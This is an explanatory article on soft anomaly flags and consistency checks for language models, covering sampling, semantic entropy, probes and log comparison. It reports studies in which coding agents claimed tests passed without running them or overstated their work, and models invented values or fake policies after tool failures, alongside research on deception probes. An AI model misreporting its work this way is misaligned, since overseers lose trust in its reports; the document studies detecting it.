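# Soft anomaly flags and metadata checks for finding inconsistencies in learned systems

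## What a soft flag is and what it can compare

A soft anomaly flag is a graded warning that the output of a learned system, such as a large language model, does not fit what its operators had reason to expect. The warning accompanies the output and prompts a closer look without blocking it. Suppose a coding assistant fixes a bug and reports that it ran the tests and they all passed. The surrounding software logs every command the assistant issues, and the log shows several file edits but no test run. A checking program compares the report with the log, finds nothing that could support the claim, and puts the answer in a reviewer's queue with a high score and a pointer to the sentence. The reviewer then runs the tests, which may well pass, since the flag means only that the claim has no support in the log, not that the code has a bug.

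In the benchmark *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, six of the final reports on newly created agents conflicted with the records, and four of those six vouched for code that had never run in its final form. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 339 disputed claims from real coding sessions with the agents' own records. Only 3.8% of the claims misstated which actions the agent had taken or when, while 69.3% overstated what its work had achieved, sometimes after real edits and checks that passed.

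A log entry can be missing partly because of the test software, not just the model. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined 469 runs in which no tool ran. The models were proprietary, and most are now old. In 462 of the runs, the model had written the tool call and the final answer in the same response, and the test software accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could run.

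"Soft anomaly signalling" is not an established technical term. *Adaptive graph-based algorithms for conditional anomaly detection and semi-supervised learning* (2026) uses a similar phrase, "soft harmonic anomaly detection", for one scoring method. The practices come from outlier detection (the statistical search for data points that differ from the rest), uncertainty estimation, interpretability (the study of what a neural network computes internally), and ordinary software monitoring.

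### Soft flags and hard blocks

The closest established parallel to a soft flag is in hospital software. Feldman, Buchalter and Hayes (2018), in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, distinguish a soft-stop alert, which a clinician usually needs only to acknowledge, from a hard-stop alert, which blocks a dangerous order or allows it only after a substantial step such as a call to a pharmacist. In the review *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, however, a soft stop requires the physician to give a reason, and an alert that needs only acknowledgement is called "passive". A soft flag on a model's output is milder than any of these alerts for the person who receives the answer, because a reviewer handles it.

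A drawback of soft warnings is that people can ignore them. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians' override rates can rise above 90%. Feldman and colleagues also cite evidence that well-designed hard stops do more to change an unsafe plan.

A hard block, however, takes effect without human review, so its designers tend to restrict it to patterns they can specify in advance. *AgentAM* (2026), an AI agent that advises on laser metal printing, has a guard for when the connection to its prediction tool fails silently. The guard replaces answers that bear known marks of fabrication with a message that no model values are available. In a trial with a neutral prompt and no tool behind the model, 90% of the answers to 505 requests for model outputs still gave numerical predictions, defect verdicts or recommended settings. The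 guard blocked 12% of the answers in that trial. A soft flag can draw on weaker evidence than a block, because a mistaken flag takes up some of a reviewer's time but doesn't withhold a good answer.

"Graded" refers to the anomaly score, a number that expresses how far an output or an internal state departs from a reference for normal behaviour. The detector flags anything that scores above a threshold. Some systems don't use a threshold. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) replaces yes-or-no alerts with a ranking of data points by how far they deviate from expectation, and reviewers decide which points deserve further inspection.

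### Unusual is not the same as wrong

An anomaly is a departure from the reference, while an error is an output that is false or fails at its task. Anomaly scores are useful because the two overlap, but either can occur without the other.

The Antarctic ozone hole is a well-known case of unusual values that were correct. NASA's satellite processing set a quality-control flag whenever the inferred ozone level fell below 180 Dobson units (a measure of how much ozone lies overhead). According to the climate-science site RealClimate, no observation before 1983 had been below 200. In the popular version of the story, NASA rejected the low values as bad data and left them out of its analyses. RealClimate calls that version "mostly true, but not quite".

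According to Kleespies's letter to *Physics Today*, *discovering the ozone hole*, people did look at the meteorological data at least once. In 1978 he mapped where the processing had failed and found that the failures for implausibly low ozone were mostly over the Antarctic. Senior scientists at the team meeting discussed his plots for most of an hour but left the matter unresolved. His recollection, which includes a limit of about 200 units, does not fit neatly with RealClimate's date of 1983. If he is right, the flag worked and the failure was in the human review. Bhartia and McPeters, both of NASA, later placed the discovery among events that happen more often than stochastic theory would predict. A reference built on past data will make such events look like faults.

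Yang and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an output looked usual but was wrong. An agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the code repository and reported "Done". Each step looked like a routine success. But the user had asked the agent to update a pull request (a proposed change awaiting approval) that tracked a branch in a contributor's copy of the repository, and it had pushed to the main repository instead. A detector tuned to odd wording or odd test results would miss this error. Someone can find it only by comparing the destination in the log with the destination in the request.

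Even a narrow, well-aimed check produces only candidates for review, and some turn out to be harmless. The audit in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) scanned responses for wording that implied a machine had run a computation, and flagged 26. On review, ten were confirmed as fabricated and the other 16 were judged honest. Under the written criterion, a response was cleared if it hedged, stated an intention or worked out the result by hand. Because the scan looked only for certain words, it may also have missed fabrications worded differently.

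### The four comparisons

Every flag needs something to compare the output with. Here, an internal inconsistency is a conflict between a model's answers, between its answer and its internal state, between its current and usual processing, or between its claims and the record. Two of these comparisons involve the model's internals, so a short description of those comes first.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern these transformations. The numbers that the layers compute are called activations, and they change with the input. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability, called a token probability, to every token that could come next. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and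 repeats the process.

The simplest comparison is to ask the model the same question several times, or in different words, and check whether its answers disagree. If the coding assistant reports 12 passing tests in one answer and 40 in another about the same run, at least one answer is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

A soft flag can compare a model's answer with its internal state, since a model may produce a statement while its activations carry information that points the other way. This comparison is aimed at lying in the sense that researchers at Anthropic study, where a model generates statements it believes to be false. Researchers usually make the comparison with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a statement is true. The probe detects a pattern that accompanied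 the label in its training examples, but a high score does not show whether that pattern amounts to a belief.

A soft flag can compare a model's processing of a new input with its usual processing, even when nobody has examples of the failure in question. The builder collects a trusted set of examples on which the model is believed to behave and compute normally, then measures how far the activations for the new input lie from the activations for that set. Flagging outputs that seem to come from unusual internal processing in this way is called mechanistic anomaly detection.

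The logic of such a score is easiest to see outside neural networks. *Conditional outlier detection for clinical alerting* (2026) scores a doctor's action y for a patient in condition x as

Anom(x, y) = 1 − P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the probability of that action under a model of past practice. An order with a probability of 0.02 for such a patient scores 0.98. The same system raises an alert only if the score stays high over two consecutive time steps and passes a threshold, which filters out brief oddities. With activations, a distance from the trusted set commonly takes the place of the probability. In both settings the score also rises under distribution shift, a difference between the data on which someone built the detector and the data it meets in use. A new and perfectly legitimate kind of task can look as strange as a fault.

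A soft flag can compare a claim with the record, as in the opening example. The record consists of metadata, which is recorded facts about an output other than its content: the model version, token probabilities, tool calls, sources and times. In *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the automated judge has instructions to search the log for a test run when an agent claims that tests pass, and to count the claim as unsupported if there is none.

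A log entry can show that a tool ran even when the tool's result doesn't support the model's response. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi and Kenzhebayev (2026) arranged for tools to run and return unusable results. In 14.10% of responses under a deployment-style prompt, the model either asserted a value that the result could not support or declined while citing an invented policy or limitation. A useful check therefore has to examine what the tool returned as well as whether it ran.

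A builder can also ask the model whether its answer is sound. The reply is another model answer, so the builder needs to check it with the same four comparisons.

What a builder can use depends on access:

| Comparison | Minimum access | What further access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer against answer | Text only, with the option of asking again | Token probabilities show how close the model came to a different answer |
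| Answer against internal state | Activations, with labelled examples for the probe | Weights let researchers run the model themselves, alter activations and see whether the answer changes |
| Present against usual processing | Activations, with a trusted set | Weights let researchers trace which parts of the network produced the departure |
| Claim against record | Logs of tool calls, sources and times | Access to the working environment lets a reviewer repeat the action |

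A company that rents a model over the internet typically has the text, its own logs and sometimes the token probabilities, but not the activations. Outside researchers can freely read activations only in models with public weights. Most of the direct evidence on internal signals comes from small models of this kind, and it may not apply to the strongest systems.

### How to score a detector

At a given threshold, a detector's true-positive rate is the share of faulty cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of normal cases it flags. Together, these rates make up its operating point. Both depend on the alarm unit, which is the item that one alarm applies to, such as a prompt, an answer or a whole task.

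FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built with the frontier model GPT-6 Astra to check work reports against logs, flags individual claims. It caught 86.98% of unfaithful claims (corresponding to 421 of 484) and flagged 2.24% of faithful ones (42 of 1,872). In one false alarm, an agent had claimed that an installation generated a certain file. In the log, the file was absent before the installation, and the installation succeeded. The human annotators accepted this as enough evidence, but the detector required a later check that the file existed. Part of a false-positive rate can therefore reflect disagreement over how much proof a claim needs. All the sessions came from public repositories, and Yang and colleagues present the tool as support for reviewers, who still make the decision.

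The base rate is the share of all cases that are faulty, flagged or not. It also changes with the alarm unit. About 21% of the claims in that evaluation were unfaithful, but 37.24% of the 435 reports in the annotated sample contained at least one unfaithful claim.

Researchers often want to compare detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, and for that they use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random faulty case scores above a random normal one, with ties counting half:

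AUROC = P(faulty score > normal score) + ½ P(faulty score = normal score).

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For example, three faulty cases with scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three normal cases with scores 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 make nine pairs of one faulty and one normal case. A pair counts as 1 if the faulty case scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 otherwise.

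| | Normal: 0.7 | Normal: 0.4 | Normal: 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty: 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty: 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Faulty: 0.4 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The points add up to 6.5, and dividing by 9 gives an AUROC of about 0.72. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would not change the result.

The same six scores give very different results depending on the threshold. At 0.8, the detector flags one of the three faulty cases and none of the three normal ones, for a true-positive rate of 1/3 and a false-positive rate of 0. At 0.5, it flags two faulty cases and one normal case, for rates of 2/3 and 1/3. At 0.3, it flags all three faulty cases and two normal ones, for rates of 1 and 2/3. Someone who knows only that the AUROC is 0.72 cannot tell which of these results a reviewer would face. The AUROC also does not reflect the base rate, and where faults are rare, false alarms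 can outnumber correct flags even at a low false-positive rate.

An AUROC also depends on what counts as a positive case. *Adaptive graph-based algorithms* describes a 2009 pilot study in which experts rated whether alerts about unusual treatment decisions were clinically useful. The alert score measured departure from past practice rather than usefulness, and it reached an AUROC of 0.64 against the experts' ratings, so a useful alert outscored a useless one about 64% of the time.

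## Comparing a model's answers with one another

A builder who can see only a model's answers, and perhaps its token probabilities, can still measure how stable those answers are. The check that takes the least compute is reading the token probabilities of a single answer. With more calls to the model, the builder can repeat the question, reword it, or ask a second question whose answer should follow from the first answer. These checks rarely require knowing the right answer, so they are useful when nobody knows it.

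### Token probabilities

A low token probability may indicate a guess. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model was probably trained on enough text about Messi to give "footballer" a high probability. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and the one the model picks will often be wrong.

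For a sentence of J tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_J, a builder can score either the average doubt or the most doubtful token:

average = −(1/J) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_J)

maximum = the largest value of −ln p in the sentence

Suppose a ten-token sentence contains a year with a probability of 0.05, while the other nine tokens have a probability of 0.95 each. The average negative log-probability of its tokens is about 0.35, and the maximum is about 3.00. In a second sentence, every token has a probability of 0.7, so the average and maximum are both about 0.36. The second sentence looks slightly worse on average, and the doubtful year in the first shows up only in the maximum.

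A third score, entropy, uses the probability p of every candidate token at a position, rather than just the chosen one. It equals minus the sum of p ln p over the candidates, and is high when many of them are about equally likely. GPT-3's interface returned only the five most likely candidates, so Manakul and colleagues had to approximate the entropy.

They tested these scores on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The results are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), where precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false and recall is the true-positive rate. A random ranking gets an AUC-PR equal to the base rate, here 73.0 out of 100. The average reached 83.2 and the maximum 87.5. When the probabilities came from a different model, LLaMA-30B, the average reached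 75.4 and entropy about 81. A builder whose supplier hides the token probabilities therefore loses much of the signal by using another model's.

These scores also work better on some models than on others. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) compared detectors on four open models and four question-answering datasets. Perplexity, the exponential of the average score above, had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.76 on the small model gemma-2-2b, but only 0.53 to 0.62 on two larger and newer Qwen3 models.

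A model also assigns probabilities to the tokens of its prompt, and Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, used these to predict errors before the model answered. They asked seven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, whether expressions in English sentences were literal or figurative. They then trained a small classifier to predict wrong answers from the probability the model assigned to each token of the sentence, its uncertainty about each next token, and two related measures.

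The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. For Qwen2.5-14B on a set of metaphors, simple averages of the input probabilities scored 0. The fuller set of measures scored 26.1 with a neural-network classifier, and 35.2 when the classifier also had measures for the marked expression. The smallest models gained little or nothing, although the paper's text claims substantial gains for every model family. On one dataset, Llama-3.2-1B scored 98.9 with both the simple averages and the fuller set. A classifier that flags every answer gets 98.9 if about 98% of the answers are wrong, so this score probably reflects how often the model failed. The method gives an early warning without requiring an extra answer, but it needs labelled errors for training, and its scores on the larger models are low.

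### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Asking a model the same question several times shows whether its answer changes. The answer can change because the model picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens.

Manakul and colleagues built SelfCheckGPT on this idea. They generated one passage with GPT-3 at temperature 0, then 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. A language model then judged whether each of the 20 samples supported each sentence of the first passage. Support counted as 0, lack of support as 1 and an unclear verdict as 0.5, and the sentence's score was the average. A sentence that 15 samples supported and 5 did not would score 0.25. This method reached an AUC-PR of 93.4, compared with 87.5 for the best token-probability score.

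The test was easier than most real uses, because nearly three quarters of the sentences were false. Manakul and colleagues also tested detection of wholly invented sentences in passages that were not entirely invented. The AUC-PR for that task was 53.2, with chance at 29.7. It rose to 65.3 when the judge compared each sentence with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples. If a builder has a trustworthy source, comparing answers with it is likely to help more than drawing further samples.

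Differences in wording are a nuisance for any sampling method. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, and a score that treats them as different answers will overstate the model's uncertainty. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by measuring entropy over meanings. Their procedure has three steps:

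1. Sample several answers to the question. They drew ten at temperature 1, plus one at temperature 0.1 to serve as the answer under test.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes that judgement.
3. Compute H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of group i.

The standard version of step 3 works out each group's probability from the token probabilities. A simpler version uses the group's share of the samples, and it performed about as well. Suppose a model gives the year of a treaty as 1848 in six answers, 1849 in three and 1850 in one. Then

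H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats.

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. The score does not identify which answer is wrong. The treaty may well date from 1848, in which case the flagged model was right most of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and on five datasets of trivia, general knowledge, biomedical questions, search queries and arithmetic problems. They withheld the supporting passages so that the models would make more mistakes. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers across the 30 pairs of model and dataset, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step.

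Long answers needed an extra stage because two biographies of the same person can differ without conflicting, for example when one covers family and the other career. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims from 21 biographies by GPT-4 and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They drew three new answers to each question and computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. This did better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true.

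Later comparisons still find that sampling has an advantage over token probabilities, though its size varies. Yao and colleagues tested SINdex, a method derived from semantic entropy that groups ten answers by numerical similarity. On the two Qwen3 models, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.81, well above perplexity. On gemma-2-2b with one reading-comprehension dataset, SINdex scored 0.78 and perplexity 0.76, a very small gain for generating nine or ten more answers. A classifier that Yao and colleagues trained on activations beat SINdex on all 16 pairs of model and dataset, using under 2% of the compute needed to generate an answer. The next section covers such classifiers, including probes that predict semantic entropy without repeated samples.

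### Errors that repeat

If all ten answers give the same wrong year, they form one group with probability 1, and the entropy is 0 because ln 1 = 0. Ten identical right answers also have an entropy of 0. Sampling detects instability, so it misses a false answer that the model gives every time.

Farquhar and colleagues' method is meant to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In one of their examples, a model names the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes as KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes as KRAS G12D. They exclude misconceptions learned from training data, systematic failures of reasoning, and lies told in pursuit of a reward. This is a serious limitation for detecting deception, because the method would not flag a model that misleads consistently.

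Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common repeated errors are. They called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all meant the same thing. They counted such errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Comparing samples therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors. The models date from 2024 and have open weights, so the trend may not hold for the strongest current systems.

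The number of "self-consistent" errors also depends on how they are defined. An answer that the model gives 95% of the time has a 46% chance (0.95¹⁵) of appearing in all 15 samples, so for some of these errors, the model would also give other answers if it were sampled more times or at a higher temperature.

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

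| Score | AUROC on inconsistent errors | AUROC on self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |

An AUROC below 0.5 follows from how the errors are defined. If every error has an entropy of 0, no error can score higher than a right answer, and the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also have an entropy of 0. If 80% of the right answers are stable, the AUROC is 0.40. The detector then does worse than chance because it flags only right answers that varied. Two of the eight measured values are slightly above 0.5, which can happen if the entropy is computed from a different draw of samples than the one used to define the errors.

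Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Checking answers against a model from another family would therefore often produce a disagreement where repeated sampling produced none. The disagreement would not show which model was right, and two models that learned the same misconception would still agree.

### Varied answers without a fault

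High entropy can also be a false alarm. If a user asks for the name of a city in Spain, ten different correct answers give the maximum entropy of 2.30 nats. A coding assistant that fixed a bug in ten different but sound ways would get the same score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not separate uncertainty due to the question itself from uncertainty due to missing knowledge.

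The grouping step also causes false alarms when it splits answers too finely. Farquhar and colleagues asked LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they print, two gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The grouping step separated the full date from the bare year, which gives an entropy of about 0.64 nats for those three answers, and the method wrongly predicted a confabulation. Grouping too coarsely hides errors. A judge that failed to distinguish G12C from G12D would group a right answer with a wrong one and produce an entropy of 0.

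How fine the groups should be depends on the use. A hospital may care about the exact day of a dose, while a reader of business history probably doesn't mind whether the answer includes the month. A builder can avoid some of these alarms by specifying the form of the answer in the prompt, such as "give the year only".

### Rephrased and logically linked questions

Rephrasing a question can reveal an answer that depends on the wording, which repeated sampling cannot do because it keeps the prompt identical. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probability of future events, then asked again in different words. OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini failed the check on 56% of question pairs from prediction markets and 53% of those from news articles. A failure meant that the two probabilities differed by about as much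 as 50% and 60% do.

If a model gives the same answer when a question is reworded, that is weak evidence that the answer is true. Paleka and colleagues cite work by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency under paraphrase and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A later section covers tests that use rephrasing as a detector on models trained to give wrong answers when a particular cue appears.

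Logic supplies further checks. The probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of a complete set of options that exclude one another. Paleka and colleagues used ten such rules and scored each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent probabilities. If a is the probability of a statement and b that of its negation, the score is

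V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the sum misses 1 by 0.1 and V is about 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for a failure. For a = 0.89 and b = 0.01, the sum also misses 1 by 0.1, but V is about 0.057. The same gap gives a higher V near 0 and 1, where it is a bigger mistake in relative terms.

How the builder obtains a model's probabilities greatly affects how consistent they appear. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items with three possible labels each, such as whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label they asked whether it applied and whether it did not, which made 480 pairs of questions. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, they read off the token probabilities of "yes" and "no". The sum of the two "yes" probabilities differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 pairs the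 model rejected both the statement and its negation. When they asked the same model to write its probabilities as numbers, the average difference was 0.122. A flag on this model would therefore go off at very different rates under the two methods, with no change in what the model had learned.

Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Its average miss was only 0.064, yet its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Jev's answers to the same question vary a little, so Li and colleagues measured that noise first and found that the violations were about five times as large. A consistency flag needs the same baseline, or it will partly record ordinary variation between calls.

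Negation is a risky basis for a flag because models handle it badly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and inserted a "not", as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight models repeated the original answer (here, "Madrid") 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, so the problem is not confined to small open models. Because every original answer was right, a flag that counted the contradiction against it would have been a false alarm each time. The six open models also repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, so such a flag would fall disproportionately on confident, correct answers.

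Yoon and colleagues traced the failure to how models process "not". In the models they examined, the word suppresses the original answer, but the suppression can be too weak if the model strongly favours that answer. Rewriting the question without "not" may avoid this problem, but it doesn't guarantee consistency. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B whether one of the other two labels applied, which means the same as the negation, and the token probabilities for "yes" were again too low.

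A forecaster's consistency is related to its accuracy, but how closely depends on the rule. Paleka and colleagues compared violations with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation was 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation it was 0.60 and −0.36, so more consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate on the news questions. These correlations compare whole forecasters and don't show whether a particular answer is wrong. A forecaster that always answers 50% is useless, yet it passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove the violations, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

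### The cost in extra calls

The costs below are for checking one answer, or one passage in the case of SelfCheckGPT:

| Check | Extra answers from the model | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | None | None |
| Token probabilities of the prompt | None | Training a classifier on labelled errors |
| SelfCheckGPT | 20 passages | One judgement per sentence and sample, or about 160 for a passage of eight sentences |
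| Semantic entropy | 10 | Comparing 9 to 45 pairs of answers, in both directions |
| Rephrasing | 1 per rewording | Writing the new question and checking that it has the same meaning |
| Statement and negation | 1 | Writing and checking the negation |
| All the linked questions of Li and colleagues | 9 | Writing questions about every label |

Checking a single negation takes less computing than drawing ten samples. Logical checks take a lot of work when someone has to write valid linked questions for every new subject. Paleka and colleagues used a language model to generate their questions and another call to reject those that did not have the intended logical form.

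Fewer samples may be enough, since SelfCheckGPT's passage scores correlated with human ratings almost as well with 4 samples (0.76) as with 20 (0.78). The grouping step of semantic entropy can run on a much smaller model than the one under test, although Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its judgements agreed well with human raters'.

How much work each alarm covers matters more than any of these savings. Ten samples of a one-line answer take little compute, but ten samples of a whole coding task require ten full runs, and some actions, such as sending an email, are not safe to repeat. More samples also do little to catch an error that the model repeats confidently. Calling a different model or comparing the answer with a log or source is likely to be a better use of the same budget for such errors.

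## Comparing an answer with the model's internal state

Repeated sampling misses an error that the model makes every time. A probe may catch such an error in a single run if the model's activations contain evidence against the answer. The open models named below have between 117 million and 70 billion parameters, and results on them may not hold for the strongest systems.

### Building a probe

Suppose a builder wants a soft flag for false answers to factual questions. Building the probe takes four steps:

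1. Collect answers from the model and label each one true or false.
2. Choose a layer and a token position, such as the last token of the answer, and save the activations at that point as a list of numbers x.
3. Fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that score = sigmoid(w·x + b) is near 1 for the false answers and near 0 for the true ones.
4. Test the probe on topics that do not appear in the training data.

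The expression w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total z to a value between 0 and 1. With two activations, x = (0.5, 2), w = (1, 1.5) and b = −2, the total is z = w·x + b = 0.5 + 3 − 2 = 1.5 and the score is about 0.82. This score isn't yet a reliable probability, because a probe trained on a set in which half the answers were false will usually score too high where only 2% are false.

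A layer often has more activations than the builder has labelled answers, and with so many weights, a probe can separate the training answers by chance. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) had 500 trivia questions and, for Qwen2.5-7B, 3,584 activations per layer, so they first compressed the activations into fewer than 200 combinations. A cruder option, which requires no fitting, is to set w to the average activations of the false answers minus those of the true answers.

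Whether the probe works can depend on the layer it reads. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested deception probes at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. Moving the probe from a fifth to two thirds of the way through the model raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 on one set of lies but lowered it from 0.64 to 0.31 on another. A builder should therefore choose the layer on separate validation data and keep it fixed for the final test.

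Testing a probe on new topics helps show whether it has learned about truth or about something else, such as city names. Tests also need to vary the form of the statements. According to Moustafa and colleagues, Bürger and others found that linear probes often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated. "The sky is green" and "The sky is not blue" are both false, but a probe can confuse negation with falsehood.

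### From token scores to one score per answer

If a probe scores every token, the builder has to pool the scores into one number per answer. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens. One token, in an invented date, scores 10, and the other 999 score 0. (These are values of w·x + b, before the sigmoid.) The mean is 0.01 and the maximum is 10, so with a threshold of 1, only the maximum would trigger a flag.

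Using the maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer answers. If each token of a sound answer has an independent 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold by accident, a 10-token answer triggers a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The section on alarm thresholds covers such false alarms, including those from Google DeepMind's probes for its Gemini models.

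When answers are short, averaging an internal measurement over the answer's tokens can work better than taking its maximum. On trivia questions, van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, got an AUROC of 0.858 with the mean and 0.795 with the maximum.

### What a high score may track

If a model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia while its activations carry information that favours Canberra, a probe could in principle detect the conflict. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, define this kind of error with the help of an imaginary, perfectly calibrated probe that can read everything inside the model. They call its output the model's internal truth belief in a claim:

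b(claim) = P(claim is supported | everything the model has computed).

An error is internal to the model if the claim is unsupported and b is at or below a chosen threshold below 0.5. If a model's activations only ever favoured Sydney, b would be high for its wrong answer, and no reader of its activations could catch the mistake without outside information.

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of training examples. Its builder may want it to track falsehood, so that it scores "Sydney" high and "Canberra" low as answers to a question about Australia's capital. If it tracks uncertainty instead, it will flag a model that was uncertain between the two cities but correctly answered "Canberra". If it tracks intent to deceive, it will flag a model that had wrongly learned that the capital was Sydney and answered "Canberra" because it was instructed to mislead. And if every lie in the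 training set followed an instruction to be dishonest, the probe may only detect that instruction, which is a surface feature of the data.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive prompts detected the deceptive prompt whether or not the deception succeeded. Such a probe could still be useful for monitoring intent, but a reviewer can't use it to determine whether the output is false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, more than the training data, the layer or the pooling method.

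### Hallucination detectors

Some probes are designed to track uncertainty. Kossen and colleagues introduced one such method, the semantic entropy probe, in 2024. It involves sampling several answers to each training question, computing the semantic entropy of each set of answers, and training a probe to predict from the model's activations whether that entropy is high. Nobody has to label answers as true or false. Once trained, the probe needs one run of the model instead of about ten. But an error that the model makes every time has an entropy of 0, so the probe learns to classify it as safe.

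Other recent detectors aim at wrong or unsupported answers directly, and they read different parts of the computation. Roy and colleagues used an ordinary linear probe on activations. The signal that van Dijk used comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Each of the model's many attention heads gives every available token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Their distance from equal weights is

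D = ln T − H,

where T is the number of tokens and H is the entropy of the weights. Equal weights on four tokens give D = 0, and putting all the weight on one of them gives ln 4, or about 1.39. A probe then combines the values from all the heads.

The D-Score needs no trained classifier, but someone must choose the layer and two thresholds. Raimondi and colleagues arrange a text's activations in a table with one column per token. Singular value decomposition then splits the table into separate directions and gives the strength of each. The D-Score counts the directions that are at least 1/τ times as strong as the strongest. With strengths of 10, 6, 3 and 0.5 and τ = 4, the cut-off is 2.5 and the D-Score is 3. The idea is that a text that conflicts with the model's information will need extra directions for the counter-evidence.

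*Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (Jeong, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tracks each token's activations from layer to layer as the leading candidate for the next token competes with the alternatives. It measures how far the activations move at each layer and how sharply they change direction, then trains a small neural network to predict hallucinations from these measurements.

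| Detector | Open models | Test | AUROC | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (Roy and colleagues) | Five, 410 million to 7 billion parameters | TriviaQA, trivia questions | 0.66 to 0.73 | Token probabilities of the answer: 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Attention divergence (van Dijk) | Mistral-7B | HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.78 | Semantic entropy 0.70, perplexity 0.55 |
| D-Score (Raimondi and colleagues) | Three, 7 to 8 billion parameters | FAVA-Annotation, texts with marked factual errors | 0.63 to 0.67 | Hidden Score, an earlier measure of activations: 0.57 to 0.58 |
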